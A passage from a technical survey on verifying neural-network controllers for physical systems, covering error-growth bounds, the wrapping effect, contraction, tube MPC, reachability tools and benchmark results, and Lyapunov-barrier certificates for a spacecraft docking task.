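$$r(t) \le e^{ct}r(0) + \bar w\,\frac{e^{ct}-1}{c},$$

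which is a form of *Grönwall's inequality*. Starting from r(0) = 0, the bound again has three cases. It grows exponentially for positive c, equals w̄t for c = 0, and never exceeds w̄/|c| for negative c.

The Lipschitz constant of F is a valid but often poor choice for c because it is never negative. The *one-sided Lipschitz constant* measures only how fast two trajectories move apart, and it is negative if they always approach each other. For ẋ = −5x, the Lipschitz constant is 5 and the one-sided constant is −5. With w̄ = 0.1, the Lipschitz constant gives a distance bound of about 440 after two seconds, while the one-sided constant gives a bound of 0.02 at all times.

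Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, derive a version of the bound in which c may change over time, so a brief expanding phase adds only the growth that occurs during it. They replace a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every instant with a neural network trained to copy its output, and they treat the copying error as the disturbance. In one ten-second example, the network is off by at most 0.19 in each coordinate of the velocity. If c were −1 throughout, this error could never move the position by more than 0.19, whereas c = 1 would allow a difference of about 4,200. The 0.19 seems to be the largest error at the grid points used for training. If so, their guarantee also assumes that the network is no worse between those points.

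### The pendulum near upright

Wang and colleagues do not analyse their pendulum in this way, but the calculation needs only their equation and constants. Near upright, sin θ is almost equal to θ. With the motor off, the update is then approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta'\\ \omega'\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.0375 & 0.045\\ 0.75 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \omega\end{pmatrix}.$$

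An *eigenvalue* of a matrix is a factor by which the matrix stretches some direction without turning it. The larger eigenvalue here is about 1.165, and its direction is that of a falling pendulum, with a velocity about 2.8 times the angle. If each step adds a shift of size 0.001 along this direction, the deviation after 20 steps, or one second, is 0.001 × (1.165²⁰ − 1)/0.165, which is about 0.12. An opponent who may use the whole box can cause a larger deviation by adding 0.001 to both coordinates at every step, which gives 0.10 rad and 0.27 rad/s after one second. For the same period, the recurrence with the maximum-norm constant of 1.65 gives a bound of 34.

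Now let the motor apply u = −0.2θ − 0.0125ω, which pushes against the lean and damps the motion. A ReLU network can compute this formula exactly, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The update becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta'\\ \omega'\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9575 & 0.04\\ -0.85 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \omega\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are now complex, with magnitude 0.894, so the pendulum spirals in towards upright, and over many steps deviations shrink by a factor of about 0.894 per step. If every step adds a new shift of up to 0.001 to each coordinate, the deviation never exceeds about 0.009 rad in angle and 0.034 rad/s in angular velocity.

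This improvement does not change the maximum-norm Lipschitz constant, which is still 1.65 because an angle error of −0.01 together with a velocity error of 0.01 becomes a velocity error of 0.0165 one step later. The recurrence applies this growth factor at every step, although the actual error does not grow this much every time. The bound after one second is therefore again 34, a thousand times the largest deviation that can ever occur.

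The bound is even looser when L is calculated from separate constants for the system and the policy, as is often necessary for a large network. The general formula is L ≤ L_x + L_u L_π. For the pendulum, L_x = 1.65, L_u = 8 and L_π = 0.2125, which gives a bound of 3.35. With no policy the bound would be only 1.65, even though the policy stabilises the pendulum. The formula uses the size of the policy's response but ignores its direction, so the bound must also hold for a policy that pushes the pendulum over.

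Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a continuous-time bound of the same form. They offer it because the exact rate is usually hard to compute for a neural network. Their bound adds a non-negative term for the network to the expansion rate of the system without feedback. If that rate is positive, the bound is too, so it can never show that a controller stabilises an unstable system.

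### The wrapping effect

The simplest over-approximation of a reachable set is a box, which gives an interval for each coordinate. At each step, a program computes which states the closed loop can reach from the current box, encloses them in a new box, and repeats.

Suppose the controlled pendulum starts with an uncertainty of ±0.01 in both angle and velocity. After one step, the angle is within about ±0.010 and the velocity within ±0.0165. The box with these sides has a corner where both are at their maximum, but no trajectory is near it. The state with the largest angle has a velocity of −0.0005 because the motor has pushed the pendulum back, so a large angle now goes with a small or negative velocity. The box does not represent this relation, so the next step starts from a region that includes corners the pendulum cannot occupy.

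The growth rate of the boxes is the larger eigenvalue of the matrix obtained by replacing each entry with its absolute value, which turns −0.85 into 0.85. This eigenvalue is about 1.079. Over 60 steps, or three seconds, the size of the true set is multiplied by 0.894⁶⁰, about 0.001, and the size of the box by 1.079⁶⁰, about 97. For example, if the pendulum starts within ±0.0033 rad and ±0.01 rad/s, the box after three seconds is ±0.32 rad by ±0.97 rad/s, although every trajectory is within 0.00003 rad/s of rest. The calculation does not yet include disturbances, so they cause none of this growth.

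| Growth factor per step | Motor off | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| true deviation, in the long run | 1.165 | 0.894 |
| box re-drawn at every step | 1.165 | 1.079 |
| maximum-norm Lipschitz constant | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| bound from separate constants | 1.65 | 3.35 |

With the motor off, re-drawing the box does not change the growth rate, because every entry of the matrix is positive. The motor's restoring push makes one entry negative, and re-drawing the box then increases the growth rate. Changing the box's proportions does not help, because no fixed proportions give a growth factor below 1.079 for this matrix.

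*Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* explains this *wrapping effect* with a rotation by 45 degrees. The rotation does not enlarge a square, but the upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. After eight such steps, the true square is back in its original position, but the box is 16 times too wide. In general, if a linear map T is applied n times, the radius of the true set grows by a factor of at most ‖Tⁿ‖, while the radius of the enclosure grows by a factor of ‖T‖ⁿ. The ratio of the enclosure's radius to the true radius can grow exponentially with n.

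The problem is much older than neural-network controllers. It comes from *interval analysis*, which calculates with guaranteed lower and upper bounds instead of single numbers. Alefeld and Mayer (2000), in *Interval analysis*, recount that Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* (1966) deals mainly with bounding the solutions of differential equations from given starting values. Moore was already trying to slow the growth of the bounds by changing coordinates along the trajectory. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, cite a 1993 chapter by Arnold Neumaier for the name of the effect. They and Harapanahalli and colleagues use the name more loosely, for any over-approximation error that builds up from step to step.

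### Real and computed growth

A computed set may get large because of the system or the calculation. The system's dynamics may amplify any existing difference, as for the falling pendulum. Even if they do not, the shifts can accumulate, as they do when L = 1. A better policy may remove growth caused by the system, but better software cannot.

The calculation itself widens the computed bounds when it ignores how variables depend on each other. Wrapping is one example, and losing the link between state and control input is another. Suppose the closed loop is x′ = x + u with u = −0.5x, and x lies between −1 and 1. The next state then lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A program that first bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5 and then adds the two intervals gets −1.5 to 1.5, so the set appears to grow by half when it actually shrinks by half.

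The last source is error in enclosing the network's output. A common method bounds a ReLU whose input lies between −h and h by drawing a straight line above the function, from height 0 at −h to height h at h. At an input of zero, this line is at h/2, but the true output is 0. The error is proportional to the width of the input interval, so a box that has grown for any other reason also makes the network's bounds less accurate.

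Harapanahalli and colleagues show how these sources combine. They bound the distance between the edges of the computed box and any true trajectory by

$$e^{ct}\cdot(\text{initial width}) \;+\; \frac{e^{ct}-1}{c}\,\big[\ell_u\cdot(\text{network error}) + \ell_w\cdot(\text{disturbance width})\big],$$

where ℓ_u and ℓ_w measure how strongly the control input and the disturbance act on the state. Dependence has no term of its own, but it enters through c, which is the expansion rate of the box calculation and not of the closed loop. The two can have opposite signs. The system ẋ = −x + 2y, ẏ = −2x − y spirals into the origin at rate −1, but in the box calculation the coupling between x and y counts as 2 in both directions, and c is −1 + 2 = 1. If c is negative, the effect of the initial width dies out over time. If c is positive, one has learned nothing about whether the real trajectories spread.

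Entesari and Fazlyab divide the error that comes from the calculation differently, into *shape mismatch error*, which occurs when the chosen shape does not fit the true set, and *propagation error*, which occurs when the method for propagating the set through the closed loop is too loose. The distinction is useful because a better shape reduces the first and a finer division of the input set reduces the second.

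### Contraction

The recurrence keeps the spread bounded whenever L < 1, and L depends on the norm. A closed loop is *contracting* if some norm makes L less than 1. The controlled pendulum is not contracting in the maximum norm, but it is in the norm

$$\lVert(\theta,\omega)\rVert_P = \sqrt{21.25\,\theta^2 + 3.94\,\theta\omega + \omega^2}.$$

Near upright, every step multiplies this quantity by 0.894, whatever the state. The states with the same value form a tilted ellipse, and the closed loop maps this ellipse to a smaller one of the same shape, so there is nothing to wrap. (Neumaier's chapter, which appeared in *Validation Numerics*, has "ellipsoid arithmetic" in its title.)

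In the new norm, a shift of 0.001 in both coordinates has length 0.0051, so the recurrence limits the deviation to 0.0051/(1 − 0.894), or about 0.048. In the original coordinates, this is at most 0.012 rad and 0.054 rad/s. The true limits are 0.009 rad and 0.034 rad/s, so the bound is too large by at most a factor of 1.6. The same three-line argument gives a useful bound with the right norm, and the difficult part is finding that norm.

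Learned controllers make that search harder. A ReLU network's linear formula changes from region to region, so small closed-loop eigenvalues in every region do not guarantee contraction. For example, suppose one region's map sends (x, y) to (2y, 0) and another's sends it to (0, 2x). Both maps have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice sends every state to zero. But a system that alternates between them takes (0, 1) to (2, 0), then to (0, 4), and so on without limit. A proof of contraction needs a single norm in which distances shrink in every region the system visits, or a norm that changes with the state in a controlled way.

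Contraction may also hold only near the undisturbed trajectory. Suppose L < 1 is known only for states within distance R of it. If δ ≤ (1 − L)R, a deviation of at most R becomes at most LR + δ ≤ R, so the system stays where the estimate is valid. With L = 0.894, this allows shifts of up to about a tenth of R. For larger shifts, the argument no longer guarantees that the system stays within R, though the controller may still work.

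### Tubes in robust predictive control

Control engineers have long designed controllers around a bounded spread. A *model predictive controller* plans a few steps ahead, applies the first control input of the plan and then plans again. The robust version, *tube MPC*, accepts that the system will not follow the plan exactly. If x̂ and û are the planned state and control input, the controller applies

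$$u = \hat u + K(x-\hat x),$$

where the matrix K sets how strongly it corrects a deviation. For linear dynamics x′ = Ax + Bu with a disturbance w on the control input, the deviation e = x − x̂ follows e′ = (A + BK)e + Bw. If A + BK has all its eigenvalues inside the unit circle, the deviation stays in a fixed bounded set, however long the system runs. This set is the sum of what the latest disturbance can do, what the one before can still do after one correction, and so on, just as 1/(1 − L) is the sum of the powers of L. The planned trajectory with this set around every point is the tube.

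For example, suppose x′ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and K = −0.5. The deviation follows e′ = 0.5e + w, so its limit is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2. If states above 1 are unsafe, the plan must stay below 0.8. If the actuator can deliver at most 1, the plan may use only 0.8, which leaves 0.1 for the correction and 0.1 for the disturbance. A stronger K makes the tube narrower but reserves more of the actuator for corrections.

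A learned policy has no explicit plan, but its undisturbed trajectory can serve as one. The difference π(x) − π(x̂) then replaces K(x − x̂) as the correction. Ordinary training does not ensure that this correction is a good one, so one has to check.

In *Robust Tracking Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models under Input Perturbations*, Cheng, Hu and Liu (2024) extend the idea to systems whose dynamics are a neural network. They say in the abstract that they prove some feedback policy bounds the growth of the reachable sets over an infinite horizon, but they argue for this in a remark rather than a numbered theorem. At each step, a verification method encloses the network between two linear functions. They assume that the coefficients of these functions differ by at most a small γ, state that one feedback matrix can then stabilise both, and conclude that the reachable sets stay bounded.

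This is plausible for small γ, but the argument has gaps. The linear functions change from step to step, and a sequence of individually stable maps can still expand, as the alternating example shows. Re-drawn boxes can also grow without bound even when the matrix is stable, as the pendulum shows, so it matters how the bounds are combined over many steps. A full proof would have to state how small γ must be and rule out both problems.

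Cheng and colleagues cite as confirmation a simulation of a Dubins car, a simple vehicle model controlled by forward speed and turning rate. The simulation starts from one initial state and runs for 35 steps of 0.1 seconds, with perturbations of at most 0.01. With feedback, the computed set expands gradually and, they report, remains bounded, whereas without feedback it grows exponentially. But 35 steps are hardly enough to distinguish a bounded set from one that grows slowly.

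The car's dynamics are also unlikely to cause the exponential growth. If the turning rate is off by at most 0.01, the heading error grows at most linearly with time, and the position error at most quadratically. At the model's top speed of 5, the position error after 3.5 seconds is at most 0.34. The exponential growth must therefore come from the enclosure, or perhaps from the network that models the car. Feedback may help here at least partly by limiting how fast the computed bounds grow.

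Cheng and colleagues also find that their reachable sets are much smaller than the tubes of standard tube MPC. On a pendulum with perturbations up to 0.1, their controller has an average tracking error of 0.38 per step, against 0.62 for tube MPC. But both controllers plan only one step ahead in these experiments. The tube is expected to be larger because it contains the lasting effects of all perturbations, while a one-step reachable set contains the effect of only one. Still, the comparison suggests that tubes built from a linearised model can be too conservative for such systems.

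### Spread and the unsafe set

Whether a given spread is safe depends on where the unsafe set lies, which a bound on the spread does not take into account. A spread of 1 cm is too much for a deputy whose planned path passes 5 mm from a forbidden position, while the pendulum with its motor off can drift 0.10 rad from upright in a second and still be far from the unsafe angle of 0.6 rad. If the task ends within that second, the exponential growth does no harm. A bound on distance alone also leaves out direction, which matters because a car 20 cm from its planned position is usually fine if the error is forward along the lane but may not be if it is to the side.

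A bound on how far trajectories spread does not show that the system reaches its goal. Ajeyemi and colleagues give an example in which a controller steers a point in the plane towards the origin, and a safety filter changes the controller's commands to keep the point out of a circular obstacle of radius 1 centred at (2, 0). The filter creates a new stable resting point at (3, 0), on the far edge of the obstacle, and several simulated trajectories end there. Trajectories near (3, 0) draw together and small shifts die out, so the bound on their spread can be small even though these trajectories never reach the origin. Proving success requires comparing the reachable sets with the goal and unsafe sets, or finding a certificate that accounts for both.

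## Computed reachable sets: what verification tools have and have not proved

Tools from several research groups over-approximate the reachable set step by step and compare it with the goal and unsafe sets. These tools have proved that controllers complete short tasks for systems with up to 12 state variables. But in most of the comparisons below, only the starting state is uncertain, so they provide little evidence about robustness to disturbances that act at every step.

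### One step of the computation

The tool starts with the initial set and repeats the same procedure at every step:

1. Enclose all outputs that the controller can produce for states in the current set.
2. Enclose all next states that the dynamics can produce from these states and control inputs.
3. Enlarge the result by δ in every direction to allow for the disturbance.
4. Enclose the enlarged set in a shape that the tool can store, such as a box.
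5. Test this enclosure against the unsafe set and the goal set.

For example, suppose the pendulum's angle is between 0.28 and 0.30 rad and its velocity is within ±0.01 rad/s. The controller applies u = −0.2θ − 0.0125ω, and δ is 0.001. The control input is then between −0.0601 and −0.0559. The tool puts these three intervals into the pendulum's equations and adds the shift, which gives a next angle between 0.265 and 0.290 rad and a next velocity between −0.284 and −0.215 rad/s. This box does not overlap the unsafe set and is not yet inside the goal set, so the tool goes on to the next step.

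The computed velocity interval is almost twice as wide as the true range, which is −0.267 to −0.232. The calculation combines the strongest push for any of these states with the smallest angle, although the controller pushes hardest at the largest angle. The next step starts from this wider box and adds its own overestimate.

Most tools model the physical system in continuous time, with a controller that updates its output at fixed intervals. They also enclose the states between updates in a set called a *flowpipe*, and use it to rule out that the system crosses an obstacle between updates, a case Definition 4.1 does not cover.

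### What the tests can prove

If no enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, then no trajectory from the initial set enters the unsafe set up to the last computed step. If the last enclosure also lies inside the goal set, every trajectory has completed the task by then. Both statements hold for all sequences of shifts up to δ. To find a certified radius, one can increase δ and repeat the computation until a test fails.

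A partial overlap between the enclosure and the unsafe set proves nothing, because the overlapping part may contain no reachable state. To refute the controller, the tool then needs an actual failing trajectory. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, searches for one by simulating random runs. It then recomputes any failing run with guaranteed bounds, since rounding errors could make an ordinary simulation wrong. An enclosure can refute a controller by itself only if it lies entirely inside the unsafe set or, when the task fixes the arrival time, entirely outside the goal.

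The goal test requires all possible states to be in the goal at the same step, so it never succeeds for the earlier example of a point that moves left from 9 towards the goal from −1.1 to 0. A tool can avoid this by discarding states once they reach the goal. At step 9 the point lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and the tool discards the states at or below 0. The remaining states move to between −1.1 and 0 at step 10, which is inside the goal, so the proof is complete.

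The computation ends at a chosen step and normally gives no guarantee about later ones. The one exception is when an enclosure lies inside an earlier one. The system then stays within the computed sets forever, because the enclosures that followed the earlier one also contain every state that can follow the later one. The computation gives no such guarantee for starting states outside the initial set or for shifts larger than δ.

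### Keeping the enclosure small

A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an error interval. The polynomial's variables are usually the coordinates of the starting state, so the tool keeps track of how later states depend on the starting state. In the earlier example, x′ = x + u with x between −1 and 1. If the tool can show only that the controller's output u is within 0.01 of −0.5x, the Taylor model gives the next state as 0.5x₀ plus an error of at most 0.01, where x₀ is the starting state. The next state therefore lies between −0.51 and 0.51, whereas plain intervals give −1.51 to 1.51.

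The error interval does not record how the controller's response depends on the old error. At the next step, the tool therefore adds the old error of 0.01, half of it again for the controller's response, and the new error of 0.01, which gives 0.025. The controller's response in fact reduces the old error, so the total cannot exceed 0.015. After ten steps, the computed error is 1.13 and the true one is below 0.02. Disturbances raise the same problem because they are not a function of the starting state. A tool must either put them into the error interval, where they grow in the same way, or give each new disturbance its own variable.

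*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reduces this growth inside the network. The tool passes a Taylor model through the network layer by layer. It stores each error interval with the matrices applied to it and evaluates their product only after the last layer. As a result, computing time grows quadratically, rather than linearly, with the number of layers.

They also enclose the ReLU function more tightly. For inputs between −h and h, they bound the ReLU from above with a *Bernstein polynomial*, a weighted average of the function's values at evenly spaced points. The largest gap, at zero, is h/2 for a straight line, h/4 for a polynomial of degree 2, and 3h/16 for one of degree 4, so raising the degree soon yields little improvement.

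Polytopes, shapes with flat faces, avoid excess growth differently, by turning their faces with the set. A box has faces in fixed directions, which causes the wrapping effect. If a square set rotates by 45 degrees, an enclosure whose faces turn with it still fits exactly. Entesari and Fazlyab choose new face directions at each step to follow the true set. The tool immrax, from Georgia Tech, adapts its polytopes to the linearised motion around one central trajectory. Adding faces makes the polytope fit the set better but takes more computation, because the tool must compute a bound for each face.

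Splitting the initial set works with any shape. Dependence and the network's nonlinearity loosen the bounds less for smaller pieces, and different pieces may reach the goal at different times, but the number of pieces grows quickly. Boxes around the controlled pendulum grow 97-fold in three seconds if the tool redraws them at every step. To keep the final boxes as small as the initial one, a tool would have to cut both coordinates into 97 parts, or about 9,400 boxes. The same growth in four dimensions would require almost 90 million. Splitting helps less against disturbances, because even a single starting state spreads into a box of width 2δ after one step. The tool then has to split again later, and each round multiplies the number of pieces.

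Finally, a tool can compute several steps at once and redraw the enclosure only at the end. For the controlled pendulum near upright, boxes redrawn at every step grow in the long run by a factor of 4.6 per second. If the tool redraws them every four steps, they shrink to 0.97 times their size each second, and if it redraws them every ten steps, to 0.26 times. The true set shrinks to 0.11 times its size. Computing more steps at once makes each calculation harder. Twelve steps of the docking policy, which has 40 hidden units, amount to one network with 480, and each shift along the way adds a variable for every coordinate.

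### ReachNN and POLAR-Express

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, wanted a method for networks with any common activation function. Earlier tools had handled either ReLU networks or networks with the smooth, S-shaped *sigmoid* and *tanh* functions. ReachNN replaces the network, over the current set, by a Bernstein polynomial P that agrees with it closely. To bound the error, it divides the set into small cells, compares the polynomial with the network κ at each cell's centre c, and allows for the variation within the cell:

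$$\text{error} \;\le\; \max_{c}\,\lvert P(c)-\kappa(c)\rvert \;+\; L\sqrt{\sum_j \Big(\frac{w_j}{p_j}\Big)^2}.$$

Here L is a Lipschitz constant of the network, w_j is the width of the set along coordinate j, and p_j is the number of cells along that coordinate. An existing program, Flow*, then uses Taylor models to propagate the result through the dynamics.

The researchers tested ReachNN on six systems, each with two to four state variables and four controllers. The table shows how many controllers each tool proved would reach the goal. Sherlock handles only ReLU networks, and Verisig only sigmoid and tanh.

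| Controllers | ReachNN | Sherlock | Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with ReLU | 6 | 6 | not applicable |
| 12 with sigmoid or tanh | 6 | not applicable | 6 |
| 6 with two kinds of function | 4 | not applicable | not applicable |

ReachNN's advantage was therefore its generality. On the ReLU controllers it took 7 to about 460 times as long as Sherlock.

Most of the remaining entries are "Unknown(n)", meaning that the enclosure was not inside the goal at any step up to n and then began to blow up. For the first system's sigmoid controller, Verisig returned Unknown(22), while ReachNN proved that the system reaches the goal after 35 steps. Huang and colleagues also ran plain intervals on this system with a mixed controller, and the enclosure exceeded the program's tolerance at 25 steps. These results reflect limits of the computation and don't show that the controllers fail. The three "No" entries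 are less clear because the paper doesn't define them, but "No" can hardly mean that the controller fails, since Verisig proved success for two of these controllers.

The error formula explains why ReachNN was slow and why a controller's Lipschitz constant matters. In another example, a pendulum on a cart with four state variables, the first controller had a computed Lipschitz constant of 874.5, and the enclosure became useless at the tenth step. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the first, with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant that reduced it to 14.7. The enclosures became much tighter, and the new controller performed comparably. But even with this network, an initial box 0.05 wide in each coordinate and a sampling precision of 0.01 require 147 cells per coordinate, or about 470 million in total. The original network would require about 6 × 10¹⁵.

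POLAR-Express avoids this sampling over the whole set by working through the network layer by layer. For the ReLU controller of the first system, ReachNN needed 3,184 seconds, while POLAR-Express took 0.17 seconds on a single thread of a slower computer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools on 29 controllers, although some tools did not support every activation function and a few results are missing. POLAR-Express proved or refuted the property for all 29. Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its tracking how each state depends on the starting state, whereas most of the other tools track only the range of possible states. That is only part of the explanation, because CORA also tracks ranges and still decided 25.

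The hardest case was a quadrotor with 12 state variables, for which POLAR-Express needed about nine minutes. Verisig 2.0 ran for five hours and failed in the first step, NNV failed after one step, and a combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow* failed after three steps. JuliaReach's enclosure exploded after 25 steps, and RINO stopped with a division by zero. CORA finished, but simulated trajectories left its computed set, which should contain every possible trajectory. A proof by such a tool therefore also depends on the tool being free of errors. The comparison comes from POLAR-Express's developers, who chose the settings for every tool and included no disturbance.

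### The 2026 competition

The workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH) holds a yearly friendly competition in which developers run their own tools on common hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for neural-network controllers. It covers four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks, though not every tool was run on every benchmark.

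| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered (controller updates) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | four tools proved it safe |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 20 s (20) or 5 s (10) | three tools proved that it stays in bounds, four that it reaches the goal |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s (50) | three tools proved that it reaches the goal |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s (10) | some starts proved safe for fixed pilot rules, others refuted |
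| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | three tools proved it |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s (20) or 0.4 s (20) | two tools proved one controller, three refuted the other |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s (20) | three tools refuted it |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s (30) | three tools proved it safe |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | two tools proved it |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | open |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 4 | 6 s (30) | two tools proved the standard controller, four the robust one |
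| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s (500) | open for the full initial set |

Manzanas Lopez (2025) reports the same verdicts for these tools on the same benchmarks as the year before, although JuliaReach has since become faster on several of them, running up to about 3.5 times as fast. The cart-pole is hard mainly because its controller acts 50 times per second, so errors can build up over 500 control steps. CORA proved it for an initial box with 40% of the full width in each coordinate, which is 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor only for a box a hundred times narrower in each of six coordinates. CROWN-Reach proved it for the full box, but had to split the box into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA took 33 seconds.

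Only the unicycle includes an explicit disturbance, an error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration, which changes the speed by at most 0.00002 over one update of 0.2 seconds. A constant error that the controller did not correct would put the car about 5 mm off after ten seconds, while the goal region is at least 40 cm wide. JuliaReach also treats the error as constant, so its proof does not cover errors that change from step to step. These results therefore show little about how large a δ the tools could handle.

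The aircraft benchmark comes closer to modeling a real opponent, because the pilot may choose among several accelerations after each advisory and the controller must be safe for every choice. None of the tools that attempted it handled all the choices together. They instead used a fixed rule to select the acceleration, such as always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. This rule is based only on the next step, and a pilot who plans further ahead might make more dangerous choices. The failures that the tools found are still real, because the rules select only accelerations that the pilot is allowed to choose.

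Navigation is the only benchmark that combines reaching and avoiding. A robot starts within 0.1 m of the point (3, 3), must avoid an obstacle between it and the origin, and must be within 0.5 m of the origin on each axis at exactly six seconds. The organisers supplied a standard controller, trained on single states, and a set-trained controller, trained on sets of states. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds without splitting the initial set. It also verified the standard controller, but had to split the set and took 412 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 25 pieces for the set-trained controller and 640 for the standard one. JuliaReach verified only the set-trained controller. Training on sets can therefore make a controller much easier to verify, though this comparison uses only one network of each kind and includes no disturbance.

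The single pendulum shows how closely a proof is tied to its model. The pendulum's angle must be between 0 and 1 rad from half a second onwards. Three tools proved this for a controller that holds its torque for 0.05 seconds at a time. Immrax instead models a controller that reacts continuously, and with that controller the pendulum arrives too late from one corner of the initial set. The proofs are correct, but the margin is so thin that this difference in timing changes the result.

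### Attempts on the docking task

The competition's docking benchmark requires only that the deputy keep to the original speed limit, which rises with its distance from the chief. The deputy starts 99 to 150 m away and can travel at most about 20 m within the limit during the benchmark's 40 seconds, so the computation ends well before docking. CORA's enclosure grows uncontrollably even though the simulations look stable. JuliaReach succeeds only if the initial velocities are at most half as large as the benchmark specifies.

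Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, but CORA's enclosure does not depend on the limit, so the limit cannot explain why the enclosure explodes. The initial set also leaves very little room for error. Its fastest state moves at 0.396 m/s, and the limit at the nearest starting position is 0.403 m/s, so an enclosure that is 8 mm/s too large at the start already overlaps the unsafe set. With the velocities halved, the margin is about 0.2 m/s.

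The POLAR-Express comparison includes an easier version, in which the position is known to within a metre on each axis and the velocity is known exactly. POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach all proved that the deputy keeps to the speed limit for 120 steps. These proofs do not cover docking either. Even if the deputy started from the nearest point, 34 m away, and always moved at the speed limit, it would need more than 140 seconds to dock. That is more than 120 steps if each step lasts one second, as in the other versions.

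Mandal and colleagues, in their paper on aerospace controllers, tried three reachability methods to prove that the system reaches its goal, and all three failed. One of them, the *forward tube*, starts from a set of states and computes a set that contains every state reachable from it in k steps, then repeats this from the new set. The proof succeeds if one of these sets lies inside the goal region, but the researchers found no sequence containing such a set.

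The *backward tube* computation starts from the goal region and searches for a set of states that all enter it within k steps, then for a set that leads into that one, until the sets include all initial states. Finding large enough sets was difficult. Motion along one axis shows part of the reason. A deputy that coasts for ten seconds ends within 0.35 m of the chief only if its position plus ten times its velocity is within 0.35 m. The states that satisfy this form a long, thin, slanted strip, and a box that fits inside it is small. If the box allows positions to vary by ±0.15 m, velocities may vary by only ±0.02 m/s. The true sets differ because the thrusters act, but they are presumably slanted too.

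The third method divides the state space into cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another if some state in the first can reach the second in one step. If the arrows form no cycle and none leads out of the grid, the system must reach the goal. The researchers covered positions up to 10 m and velocities up to 1.6 m/s on each axis, and chose the cells so that one step could lead only to a neighbouring cell. They found cycles, which became longer as they refined the grid, and every cell had some path leading out of the grid.

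The paper shows one such path. The deputy approaches the chief for three cells and then turns away along y. It moves at least 6.25 m in that direction over five one-second steps, which no real deputy could do because the speed along y in those cells is at most 0.09 m/s. Each arrow is correct for some state, but the next arrow may start from a different state on the far side of the cell. The path therefore crosses a 1.6 m cell in one second, which would take a real deputy about 18 seconds. Finer cells reduce these jumps, but the number of cells grows with the fourth power of the resolution. The researchers judged further refinement too difficult and abandoned the method.

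They had more success with *k-induction*, which considers every state in a region and not only those reachable from the initial set. They used Marabou, a program that either finds a counterexample to a property of a neural network or proves that none exists. For every state with positions up to 25 m and velocities up to 0.2 m/s on each axis, they proved that after some number k of steps at least one of two quantities has fallen by more than a fixed ε:

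$$|x_k|+|y_k| < |x_0|+|y_0|-\varepsilon \quad\text{or}\quad |\dot x_k|+|\dot y_k| < |\dot x_0|+|\dot y_0|-\varepsilon .$$

The proof needed 71 subregions. The required k was at most 12, with an average of 5 and a median of 3. Half of the subregions took less than two seconds, but the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the goal were the hardest.

The original benchmark controller, with 256 units in each of its two layers, had failed the same check in many regions. In one counterexample, it steered the deputy steadily away from the chief before turning back. The researchers therefore trained a smaller network and rewarded it for reducing the distance |x| + |y|. The proof applies to this second controller, which they designed to be easy to verify.

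Even so, the result does not prove that the deputy arrives. It shows that the deputy must eventually get closer, because its speed cannot keep falling. But the deputy may then move away again. For example, its distance and speed could alternate between (1.0, 0.2) and (1.1, 0.1). The speed falls in one step and the distance in the next, so the property holds with k = 1, but the deputy never arrives. A weight on a spring behaves similarly, slowing down on the way out and getting closer on the way back. The check also assumes that there are no disturbances, and it covers only states inside the region without proving that the deputy stays there.

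Ruling out such cycles would require proving that once a deputy has begun to approach the chief, it always gets at least ε closer within k steps. Mandal and colleagues left this to future work and instead used a certificate to obtain their complete proof for docking.

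## Certificates checked one step at a time

The complete docking proof by Mandal and colleagues uses a second neural network as a certificate instead of reachable sets. The network assigns a number to every state, and they proved that this number falls at each step until the deputy docks. The check covers one step at a time, starting from any relevant state, so errors do not accumulate across steps as they do in an enclosure. The same method covers disturbances if the number falls for every next state the disturbance could produce.

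### The three conditions

A *Lyapunov-barrier certificate* for a controller π is a function V that never drops below some number c and satisfies three conditions, with constants α > β > c and ε > 0:

$$\begin{aligned} V(x) &\le \beta && \text{for every } x \in X_I,\\ V(x) &\ge \alpha && \text{for every } x \in X_U,\\ V(x) - V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) &\ge \varepsilon && \text{for every } x \notin X_G \text{ with } V(x)\le\beta . \end{aligned}$$

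The name comes from two older tools. A Lyapunov function behaves like the energy of a system with friction, which keeps falling until the system comes to rest. A barrier function has high values on unsafe states, and one proves that the system never reaches those values. When a single function V has both properties, its decrease keeps the system out of the unsafe states. Because V also has a lower bound, it cannot keep decreasing forever, so the system must reach the goal.

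The certificate's value has to fall by at least a fixed ε at each step. If any decrease were enough, the decreases could shrink so quickly that the system never reaches the goal. For example, a point that starts at 2 and halves its distance to 1 at every step always moves down but never reaches a goal below 1.

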